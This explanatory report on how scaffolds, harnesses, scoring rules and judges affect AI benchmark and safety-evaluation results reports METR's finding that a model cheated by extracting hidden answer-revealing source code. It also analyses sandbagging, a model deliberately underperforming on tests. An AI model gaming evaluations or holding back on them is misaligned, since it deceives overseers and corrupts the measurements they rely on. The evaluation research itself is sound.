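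Opus 4.5 received an ability score of 2.61, while the scaffolds ForgeCode and Claude Code received 0.77 and −0.71. On a task of average difficulty for SWE-bench Pro (0.41), the formula predicts that Opus 4.5 would succeed 82% of the time with Claude Code and 95% with ForgeCode. For the much older GPT-4o, with an ability of −2.71, the same switch raises the prediction from 2% to 9%. The switch multiplies the odds by 4.4 for both models, so ability and scaffold don't interact in log-odds. They do interact in percentage points, since Opus 4.5 gains 14 points and GPT-4o gains 7.

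Ge and colleagues checked the model terms against runs with a fixed scaffold. Terminal-Bench's creators had run every model with the Terminus 2 scaffold, so an ordinary Rasch analysis of those runs gives abilities that scaffold choice can't distort. These abilities had a correlation of 0.974 with those estimated from the full data, which covered 38 models in 112 model-scaffold pairs. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the Terminus 2 runs make up about a third of the pairs in the full data, so the two estimates share much of their evidence. The average model also appears with only two other scaffolds, which Ge and colleagues suggest may explain the high figure.

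A better test is to predict results for pairings of model and scaffold that were left out of the data, where each model and each scaffold still appears in other pairings. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93.0% of the time. The figure was 85.2% for a method that used only how often other agents solved each task, and 94.9% for an ordinary analysis that included the hidden results.

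That is good enough for predicting scores, but it provides little evidence about interaction, because task difficulty determines most of the ranking. In a related test, the sum of the two abilities scored 93.9%, while the larger ability alone scored 93.7%, even though using it alone assumes that the weaker one contributes nothing. A test that barely separates these two theories could easily miss an interaction that matters for a particular model.

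The additive model can make wrong predictions when a scaffold helps one AI model more than another. In a hypothetical case, models A and B both succeed half the time on a task with a generic scaffold. A's developer then builds a scaffold tailored to A, which raises A's success rate to 88% but does nothing for B. If nobody has run B with the new scaffold, the additive model fits the three available results perfectly by treating A and B as equally able and the new scaffold as worth two units of ability. It therefore predicts 88% for B when the true rate is 50%, and the error can't be detected without running B with the new scaffold.

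This problem is common in the real data because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once. The ability estimate for such a scaffold also includes any special fit with the one model it was paired with. Ge and colleagues warn that independence may no longer hold as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds, and Starace already found in a controlled comparison that scaffold effects differed significantly between models. The additive estimates are therefore safest for scaffolds used with models from many developers.

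### How large the effects are now

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and goals. Its score reflects how few actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

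The two headline scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, as ARC Prize's results show:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter harness scores 80.5 points higher than the Standard harness at low effort and 35.9 points higher at maximum effort. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45.2 points with the Standard harness and only 0.6 with the Provider Adapter.

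A score of 98% has almost no room to rise, which can make effort and harness appear to interact strongly even when they don't. If we treat the scores as success rates and assume that the effects of effort and harness add on the log-odds scale, the other three results predict 99.7% for maximum effort with the Provider Adapter. The actual score was 98.6%, so an additive model explains most of the pattern. These games are too easy for Astra to show whether a real interaction remains.

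OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

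OpenAI recommends these settings to anyone comparing models, because its own products use them. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support its diagnosis. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and now reports both results. The Provider Adapter figure is the better one for forecasting what Astra will do for customers, because it was measured with elicitation closer to what they will have.

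Mixing the two harnesses gives a misleading comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Of that 92.1-point difference, 54.9 points come from replacing Sol with Astra under the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from then changing Astra's harness and effort setting. The split might be quite different if the harness and effort setting were changed before the model, but calculating it would require Sol's score on the same games with the Provider Adapter.

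Scoring rules can matter even more than harnesses. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
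|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may be false. Counting it as success measures the ability to get a passing grade by any means. Discarding the attempts can bias the result, because whether a model cheats can depend on both the task and the model. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

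The choice of scoring rule also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Under the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Ranking the models fairly under another rule would require rescoring the others too. METR says the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so part of this apparent scoring problem may come from elicitation.

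Academic papers also often test models that are less capable than the best available. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, covers studies of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science, including the full text of 4,766 papers. It found that the model tested in the median paper was 10.85 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of model capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the same index.

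The gap is also widening, by about 5.5 points a year. In the audit's exploratory analysis, normal peer-review delays account for only about a quarter of it. Only 18.4% of the full texts include test dates, so readers often can't tell how far behind a model was when it was tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor call this shortfall the "publication elicitation gap", but the number measures the difference between two models, not how much better the model in the paper would have performed with a better scaffold. Readers often can't judge that themselves, because only 21.2% of the full texts that tested a model with a reasoning mode report whether that mode was on.

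### What noise does to a decomposition

Random error in a capability measure predictably biases the split between direct and indirect effects. In an invented example, strong elicitation raises a competence score M by a = 0.4, and each unit of M raises the harm rate by b = 0.5. Elicitation also raises the harm rate directly by 0.10, and it does not interact with M. The indirect effect is a × b = 0.20, so the total effect is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30.

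Evaluators don't observe M. They observe M plus random noise, which has no relation to elicitation or harm. The reliability of their measure is the share of its variance that comes from M:

λ = variance of M / (variance of M + variance of the noise)

Both variances are taken among runs with the same elicitation. Suppose λ is 0.7.

The noise doesn't change the average score under either elicitation, so the estimate of a is still 0.4. But when analysts regress harm on elicitation and measured competence together, the coefficient for competence shrinks to λ × b = 0.35, because 30% of the variation in the measure is unrelated to harm. The estimated indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. The total effect is still 0.30, since estimating it doesn't involve M, so the estimated direct effect rises to 0.16. The share of the effect that operates through competence appears to be 47%, but the true share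 is 67%. Running more tasks would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error.

Errors that are not purely random can instead inflate the indirect effect. For example, if the same grader judges both competence and harm, a misread transcript may affect both scores. Counting Sol's exploits as successes would similarly inflate the effect, because every detected exploit would raise the scores for both competence and unauthorised behaviour.

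The simplest remedy is to measure competence several times and use the average. With n independent measurements, the reliability becomes nλ / (1 + (n − 1)λ). Four measurements raise it from 0.7 to 0.90, which brings the estimates to 0.18 and 0.12. Repeats under one prompt all share that prompt's influence, so evaluators should also vary the wording and settings. Averaging is appropriate only if harm depends on the model's general ability at the task. If harm depends on the result of a particular run, that result is the mediator, and evaluators should improve the grading instead.

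A latent-variable model combines several indicators of competence, such as the tests a program passes and an expert's rating of it. It uses their agreement to estimate how much each indicator reflects the underlying trait, and it estimates the trait's effect on harm in the same step. This works if the indicators' errors are unrelated and no indicator affects harm directly. Item response theory can provide the measurement part. Analysts who instead estimate abilities first and then treat them as exact in a regression will usually bring back some of the bias.

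If the reliability is already known, analysts can divide the estimated coefficient by it. Here 0.35 / 0.7 recovers the true coefficient of 0.5, and with it the effects of 0.20 and 0.10. The calculation needs the reliability within each condition. If half the runs use strong elicitation and M has a standard deviation of 0.2 within each condition, the reliability over all runs is 0.82, because the difference between conditions counts as real variation. Dividing by 0.82 would give an indirect effect of only 0.17. Reliability is often uncertain, so it is better to report a range of estimates. Assuming a reliability of 0.6 gives an indirect effect of 0.23, and assuming 0.8 gives 0.175.

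### When a model holds back

None of these remedies helps if a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A sandbagging model may hold back under every prompt evaluators try, so the scores can agree closely and still be far too low. Evaluators who treat their best score as close to the ceiling assume that more effort would have revealed any remaining skill. That assumption is reasonable when the obstacle is a poor prompt or a missing tool, but not when the model is sandbagging.

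In the Rasch model, the chance of success on a test becomes σ(θ − δ − β), where δ is the amount the AI model holds back. If every result comes from a test and δ is the same throughout, evaluators can't use the data to distinguish a weak model from a strong one with a large δ. The best score is still a lower limit on the model's ceiling, but evaluators no longer have grounds for believing that it is close to that ceiling. The decomposition also becomes less reliable, because measured capability now depends partly on disposition. Retraining that only stopped a model from holding back would look like an increase in capability, and analysts would attribute any change in harm that followed to capability.

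Fine-tuning a model to do well on similar tasks may remove deliberate underperformance. This can work only if the model also holds back on the training tasks and graders can tell a deliberately weak answer from the model's best. Telling them apart becomes harder as models become more capable than the people grading them. A sudden dip below the trend set by earlier models would be a warning sign that a model is holding back, but many dangerous skills have no smooth trend to compare with.

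METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model needs to recognise a test before it can hold back only when tested, but this awareness is not evidence that Sol was sandbagging. When Sol cheated, it was trying to score higher.

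## Crossing models, scaffolds and test formats in one experiment

The additive model of ability predicted how model B would score with a scaffold that nobody had run it with. Evaluators can measure such scores directly with a factorial experiment, in which they run every model with every scaffold on the same questions. They can cross other factors, such as test format, in the same way.

### What the design identifies

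The effect of a scaffold on one model is that model's score with the scaffold minus its score without it. The average of these effects over all the models is the scaffold's main effect. If the scaffold's effect differs between models, model and scaffold interact.

The differences are causal because the evaluators decide which scaffold each run gets, and every scaffold gets the same questions. No trait of a model or a question can influence the assignment, so there is no confounder to adjust for. The experiment identifies the total effect of everything the scaffold changes. For example, the map-reduce scaffold that Gringras tested adds instructions, multiplies the calls to the model and hides the answer options from most of those calls. Analyzing the scores alone cannot show how much each change contributes to the effect. Likewise, comparing two models in such an experiment gives the effect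 of replacing one model with another, which is not the same as the effect of capability.

Analysts lose this protection if they drop runs because of something that happened during them. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the scoring program could not read 1.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's direct answers and 3.4% of its answers under the ReAct scaffold. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as failures, but raised it by 0.6 points if analysts discard them. The scaffold affects which answers are unreadable, so discarding them leaves a different set of questions on each side of the comparison. Counting them as failures keeps the comparison that the evaluators set up, and clinical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

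### Six models under four configurations

Gringras tested DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in four configurations:

- a direct call, with no scaffold
- ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates written reasoning with tool use
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer and the first copy may revise it once
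- map-reduce

The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a third set for sycophancy. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that only sound harmful. The experiment produced 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were the sycophancy answers recorded for Gemini, which had come from the wrong model.

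Models gave the safe response 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The map-reduce rate was 7.3 points lower than the direct rate (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

Gringras used an equivalence test to show that ReAct and the critic had negligible effects, because a non-significant result could also come from an experiment too small or noisy to detect a large effect. In this test, the researcher states in advance the largest difference that would not matter, here 2 points, and then checks that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that margin. The interval was −1.19 to −0.30 points for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic, so both passed. Neither interval includes zero, so both losses are also statistically significant.

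These are averages over four benchmarks, and the separate results look quite different. This table shows the changes in points, using only questions that have results both with and without the scaffold.

| Benchmark | Direct score | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |
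| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |

Only four of the twelve changes pass the equivalence test: ReAct on BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy, and the critic on XSTest/OR-Bench. The critic's average change is −0.8 because its loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA mostly cancel. The pooled result should therefore not reassure a developer worried about social bias.

A rise or fall in score also doesn't always show whether a model became safer. The critic lowered BBQ scores because it made models too cautious. Their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. On XSTest and OR-Bench, the model should answer three quarters of the prompts, so a scaffold that weakens all refusals will tend to raise the score. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's rate of refusing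 harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

Gringras lists several limits. The scaffolds were plain default versions, and fewer than a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool. The benchmarks cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, but not dangerous capabilities or deception. Three of the four are multiple-choice, so scores can depend on whether a scaffold hides the answer options. A variant that restored them recovered part of the loss for four of five models. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which is a conflict of interest. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points, still far outside the margin.

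### Clustering, repeats, blinding and pre-registration

The 60,112 responses cover only 2,617 questions, and responses to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Gringras therefore calculated the confidence intervals with a clustered bootstrap. This method draws 2,617 questions at random, allowing repeats, takes every response to each of them and recalculates the effect. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

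For ReAct, the interval runs from −1.2 to −0.2 points. Treating all responses as independent would have given −1.7 to +0.2. Clustering narrows the interval for this difference because a hard question is hard with or without the scaffold, so its difficulty cancels out. For a single average score, clustering would normally widen the interval. In both cases, the interval shows how the result might vary with new questions, but it gives little information about other models because every draw uses the same six.

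Gringras ran each question once in each combination, with the sampling temperature at zero where the model allowed it. Single runs are enough to estimate averages but not to explain individual changes. In 14.8% of 46,354 paired comparisons, a response passed in one condition and failed in the other. Map-reduce changed the result on 30.9% of items in a control set of factual questions about AI, but the average moved by only 0.8 points. Some of these changes may be chance variation between runs, and repeated runs would be needed to tell how many.

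Evaluators also need to check that each repeat is a new response from the model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran every judgement three times and found that 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical because an intermediary service was returning cached responses. Without this check, the grader would have looked almost perfectly consistent.

To blind the grading, Gringras's software first removed signs of which scaffold and model had produced each response. A program matched 80.7% of the responses to an answer key, so blinding made no difference to them. Gemini 3 Flash judged the rest, and Opus 4.6 agreed with it on 94.7% of the re-graded records that Gringras could match to an analysed response. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for keywords, a method that would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In a side test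 of commercial agent software, another scoring program misread the "I" in "I can determine that" as answer option I. Fixing this reduced an apparent 48-point gap between two products to 15 points.

Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. This makes failed predictions and changes of plan visible. Gringras predicted that scaffolds would leave TruthfulQA scores unchanged, but map-reduce lowered them by 19 points. The original "sycophancy" questions turned out to test factual knowledge, so Gringras replaced them through an addendum and kept the originals as the control set. Mistral was added late, and the final statistical model differs from the registered one. To check that such choices did not produce the main result, Gringras ran 18 versions of the analysis, varying the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. Map-reduce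 significantly lowered safety in all 18.

### The format experiment

After the map-reduce result, Gringras suspected that answer format caused much of the loss and ran a second experiment to test this. It used 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and a written version, with five models and two ways of calling them, for 4,400 records. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but after seeing the main results, and so labels the experiment exploratory.

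| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual recall about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, models scored about 5 to 20 points higher when they wrote their own answers. The sycophancy gap ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Opus 4.6. The factual-recall result comes from ten questions and its interval runs from −16 to +15 points, so it is too imprecise to be evidence of no effect.

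Like GPT-5.2's BBQ scores from the same experiment, all these gaps combine the effects of format and grading, because the experiment includes only two of the four combinations of format and grader. Having the language model that judged the written answers also grade the multiple-choice responses would separate the effect of changing the grader from the effect of changing the format under one grader. Even then, the judge might make different mistakes on a paragraph than on a letter. Gringras considers blinded re-grading by people the stronger check.

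A generally lenient judge cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would have raised the MMLU scores too. But the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on MMLU. In written form, a few MMLU questions also still referred to answer options that were no longer there. Removing three of these questions reduces the MMLU gap in the direct runs from 8.8 points to 6.0.

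In half of the runs, three calls to the model each received the full question and a fourth combined their answers. This made almost no difference to the results. In multiple-choice format, 772 of 1,100 responses passed both with and without the extra calls. In written format, 843 of 1,100 passed when the model was asked directly and 837 of 1,100 passed with the extra calls. Splitting work across several calls therefore barely lowered the pass rate when every call saw the whole question. Map-reduce in the main experiment did not let every call see the whole question.

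### Why a small share of variance can hide a large effect

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the 60,112 results each factor explains. The benchmark explains 15.1% and the scaffold 0.5%. Scaffolds may still matter, because a factor's share of the variance does not measure the size of its effect.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. With an overall pass rate of 73.7%, a single pass-or-fail result has a variance of 0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194. The average scores of the four configurations (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of 0.00086, which is 0.44% of 0.194. This is close to the published figure of 0.5%, which also adjusts for model and benchmark. So a scaffold that causes one extra failure in every 14 questions accounts for less than half a percent of the variance, mostly because individual pass-or-fail results vary so much.

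The share of variance attributed to benchmarks depends heavily on the researcher's choice of benchmarks. Judging by the direct scores above, the benchmark accounts for about 21% of the variance in the runs without a scaffold. It would account for about 3% without the sycophancy questions, which are hard for almost every model. Neither figure describes something a developer could change about a product. The gap between 15.1% and 0.5% mainly reflects that one set of questions was much harder than the others.

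A main effect also leaves out effects that cancel. These are the rates of non-sycophantic answers for the five models with valid data:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |

The changes add up to 2.3 points, so their average, the main effect, is 2.3 / 5 = 0.46 points. But the average of the squared changes is 133, of which the main effect contributes only 0.46² = 0.2. Nearly all of map-reduce's effect on sycophancy scores is therefore interaction. A typical change is √133, or about 11.5 points, and the average change doesn't predict its direction.

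The largest spread in the study was on TruthfulQA, where DeepSeek scored 47.5 points higher with its best configuration than with its worst. A company that plans to deploy one model with one scaffold needs the result for that combination.

### Generalizability theory

Developers and regulators still like to have one safety score per model. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed for educational testing, estimates how far such a score would hold up under different testing conditions. It treats the conditions in a study as a sample from a larger set and asks how much of the variation between models' average scores would persist with a new sample:

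G = (variance of models' true averages) / (variance of models' true averages + error variance)

The error variance comes from the interactions. If a model does unusually well on one benchmark, its average depends on whether the study included that benchmark. G runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the models' averages in this study and their averages in another study with newly drawn scaffolds and benchmarks.

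Gringras obtained a G of 0.251 from the five models with complete data. The models' true averages had an estimated variance of 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Together, these figures imply an error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a model's apparent lead is more likely to come from the choice of tests than from the model. Most of the error comes from the interaction between model and benchmark. Gringras estimates that using 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise G to 0.51.

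The 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so five models are too few to tell a useless composite score from a very good one. G rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and was 0.00 before data exclusions. Gringras concludes that a single score can't support a decision about whether to release a model. That is reasonable given the lack of evidence that the composite is reliable, though the result is not proof that it is unreliable.

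The calculation treats the four benchmarks as interchangeable samples of "safety", but resisting stereotypes and resisting flattery may be different traits. If so, the low G would not be a flaw in the tests, and the remedy would be to report the traits separately instead of adding more benchmarks.

### Judges and prompts

The same theory explains why adding questions cannot fix every problem with a test graded by a language model. Anand collected 350,000 judgements of 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompt configurations. Nine judge models scored the answers from 0 to 5 on questions from three public benchmarks and a fourth set chosen to separate strong systems from weak ones. When evaluators compare systems, the error variance is

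σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

Here nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ are the numbers of questions, judges and repeats. The first term arises because some questions suit some systems better than others, and more questions shrink it. The second arises because some judges favour some systems on every question. For example, a judge that gives long answers higher scores will favour a wordy system however many questions it grades. This term contains no nᵢ, so only more judges can shrink it. The last two terms cover combinations of system, question and judge, and variation between repeats.

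With one judge and unlimited questions, every term except the second disappears, and the reliability (the same ratio as G) reaches a ceiling:

σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

where σ²ₛ is the variance of the systems' true scores. On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the ceiling was 0.798 for the six current judges. One judge can therefore never reach the customary standard of 0.8. A ceiling of 0.798 means that σ²ₛⱼ is about a quarter of σ²ₛ, so a second judge would raise the ceiling to 1 / (1 + 0.253/2) = 0.89. With only 30 questions, Anand calculates that it takes five judges to reach 0.8.

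The ceiling depends on who judges and how. It fell to 0.600 when Anand added three judges, including a deliberately weak one. In a matched comparison, it rose from 0.623 to 0.798 when the judges used MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised it to 0.986, although that figure comes from only 11 systems. In these pairwise judgements, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can correct for this by running both orders, but pairwise preferences don't give them a rate of harmful behaviour, which they often need.

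Adding judges reduces only the errors on which the judges differ. If every judge prefers confident answers, averaging their judgments preserves that preference. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so a panel from one company is less independent than its size suggests. The formula also covers only comparisons between systems, so it leaves out any leniency a judge applies equally to all of them.

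Anand measured the quality of answers, so the specific ceilings may not apply to safety grading, but the same algebra applies. In Gringras's format experiment, Gemini 3 Flash judged all the written answers. Testing 22,000 questions instead of 220 would make the measured gaps more precise, but it would not remove any bias that judge has towards particular models.

Prompts create the same problem, since every question shares the context term in Jo and Wilson's equation. Gringras tested the effect of instructions on 300 questions from BBQ and 300 from TruthfulQA. Three chains each made the same four calls to a model but differed in how aggressively they told it to review its answer. The most aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models compared with a direct call, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 for Mistral. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions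 raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 0.4 points for Opus and 18.7 for Llama 4. With the mildest instructions, BBQ accuracy never moved by more than 4 points, so the wording mattered more than the number of calls. Gringras reports these results as descriptive, without the statistical tests in the registered plan.

A factorial experiment can therefore include prompts and judges as factors alongside models and scaffolds. Five prompt wordings and two judges would multiply the cost by up to ten, but evaluators can partly offset this with fewer questions, since extra questions add little past a certain point.

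### Two experiments with agents

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown compounds, for more than 25,000 runs. According to the abstract, the base model accounts for 41.4% of explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%, which seems to support the view that scaffolds matter little.

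Those percentages are not comparable with Gringras's. Ríos-García and colleagues first used item response theory to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain from a separate set of questions, then built a statistical model that predicts success from these abilities, the task and the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explains, and the task for 30.1%, whereas Gringras's percentages are shares of the total variance. The 41.4% also measures how well estimated reasoning ability predicts success, not the effect of improving a model's reasoning, because the researchers did not vary reasoning ability experimentally.

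The 1.5% does show that these two scaffolds gave similar results. But both scaffolds, ReAct and a structured way of calling tools, wrap the model in a simple loop. The models differed much more, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and lacked much of the knowledge that some domains required. A study with three closely matched models and two very different scaffolds could easily find a larger effect from the scaffold than from the model. Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the agents' poor reasoning, such as ignoring evidence in 68% of transcripts. Results from two scaffolds are weak evidence for that. They have better evidence from a separate experiment, in which they gave agents part of a successful earlier run. On the hardest kinds of task, this helped only when the agents received nearly the whole solution. The 68% figure depends on one judge,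 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the reasoning steps in all the transcripts, including its own.

Starace found that scaffolds had much larger effects on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The pre-registered experiment crossed five models with three scaffolds: ReAct, a team of planner, actor and rater, and a planner followed by an executor. Each combination attempted 139 questions, spread over two difficulty levels, three times each. Counting every attempt, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 4 to 23 points on the easier level and from 6 to 20 on the harder one.

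The headline figure is higher, at 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder level. It excludes attempts interrupted by a software fault, which affected Anthropic's models, mostly with the two planning scaffolds. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, which is what a user would have got at the time. Starace prefers the larger figure because the fault had nothing to do with the scaffolds' design. But the choice of scaffold affected which attempts were interrupted, the same problem as with Gemini's unreadable answers. The 28-point figure estimates the gap without the fault only if the interrupted attempts were otherwise typical. If the fault struck more often on difficult questions, excluding those attempts exaggerates the benefit of planning.

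The ReAct runs also used different tools. They had a full web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the combined effect of the scaffold and the tools. Only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds isolates the effect of scaffold structure.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. With interrupted attempts excluded, this held on the easier level, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder level, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. A test for interaction between scaffold and model was highly significant whether or not interrupted attempts were counted, so the scaffold's effect did differ between models. An evaluator who had tested only the easy questions might have concluded that Opus, the strongest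 model, needed no special elicitation, and would then have underestimated it on the hard questions, where it had the largest gap.

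## Changing the suspected intermediate step directly

A scaffold usually changes several things at once. If evaluators suspect that one of them changed the safety score, they can also vary it on its own. For example, if they think map-reduce lowers scores because it hides the answer options, they can put the options back and see whether the scores recover.

### Assigning a mediator instead of observing it

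Reading transcripts takes less work but gives weaker evidence. Gringras looked for an explanation of sycophancy in the sub-questions that models wrote under map-reduce. About 38% of the sets of sub-questions mentioned the fictional user's political leaning, values or opinions. The final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time with such a mention and 60.3% of the time without one. The mentions may have made the model more likely to agree with the user, or some topics may make both the mentions and the agreement more likely. Gringras assigned the scaffold but not the content of the sub-questions, and so does not claim that the mentions caused the sycophancy. A program that deleted these details from a random half of the sub-questions would test directly whether they did.

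Acharya and colleagues describe the general design. Researchers assign the treatment at random, and they also assign each case to an arm of the experiment. In one arm they leave the mediator alone, and in the others they fix it at a chosen value. In the survey about Supreme Court nominees, 764 respondents saw profiles without a party label and 886 saw profiles with one. The first group shows the total effect of a nominee's race, and the second shows the controlled direct effect with the party fixed. The eliminated effect is the difference between the two:

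Eliminated effect = [Y(a, natural) − Y(a, fixed)] − [Y(b, natural) − Y(b, fixed)]

Here a and b are the two treatments, and each Y is the average outcome in one arm. Researchers don't have to measure the mediator in the natural arm, which helps when the mediator is hard to score, as a belief is.

The eliminated effect usually combines the natural indirect effect with an interaction. Researchers could separate the two by assuming that the treatment's direct effect on each case is the same at every value of the mediator, but Acharya and colleagues consider this assumption highly unrealistic in most settings. However, if treatment b always gives the mediator the value at which researchers fix it, the interaction is zero and the eliminated effect equals the natural indirect effect.

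Even the controlled direct effect requires an exclusion restriction, meaning the method of fixing the mediator must affect the outcome only through the mediator. A party label could violate this by making respondents think the survey is about partisanship, so that they give party more weight.

### Putting the answer options back

In map-reduce, the final call receives the whole question, but the worker calls that answer the sub-questions do not. Gringras logged 150 runs to trace the answer options. Option markers appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts.

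Gringras then built a variant that adds the options to every worker prompt, along with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA, under three conditions. The table shows the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
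| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |
| All five (of 1,000) | 854 | 681 | 784 | 60% |

Map-reduce lowered the score across the five models from 85.4% to 68.1%, a total effect of −17.3 points. Restoring the answer options raised the score to 78.4%, so the controlled direct effect of map-reduce with visible options is −7.0 points and the eliminated effect is the remaining −10.3. For Opus, restoring the options reduced the loss from 16 points to 1.5.

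A direct call always shows the model the options, so making sure they are visible changes nothing in that condition. The exception therefore applies, and −10.3 points is also the natural indirect effect, provided this intervention changed only whether workers could see the options.

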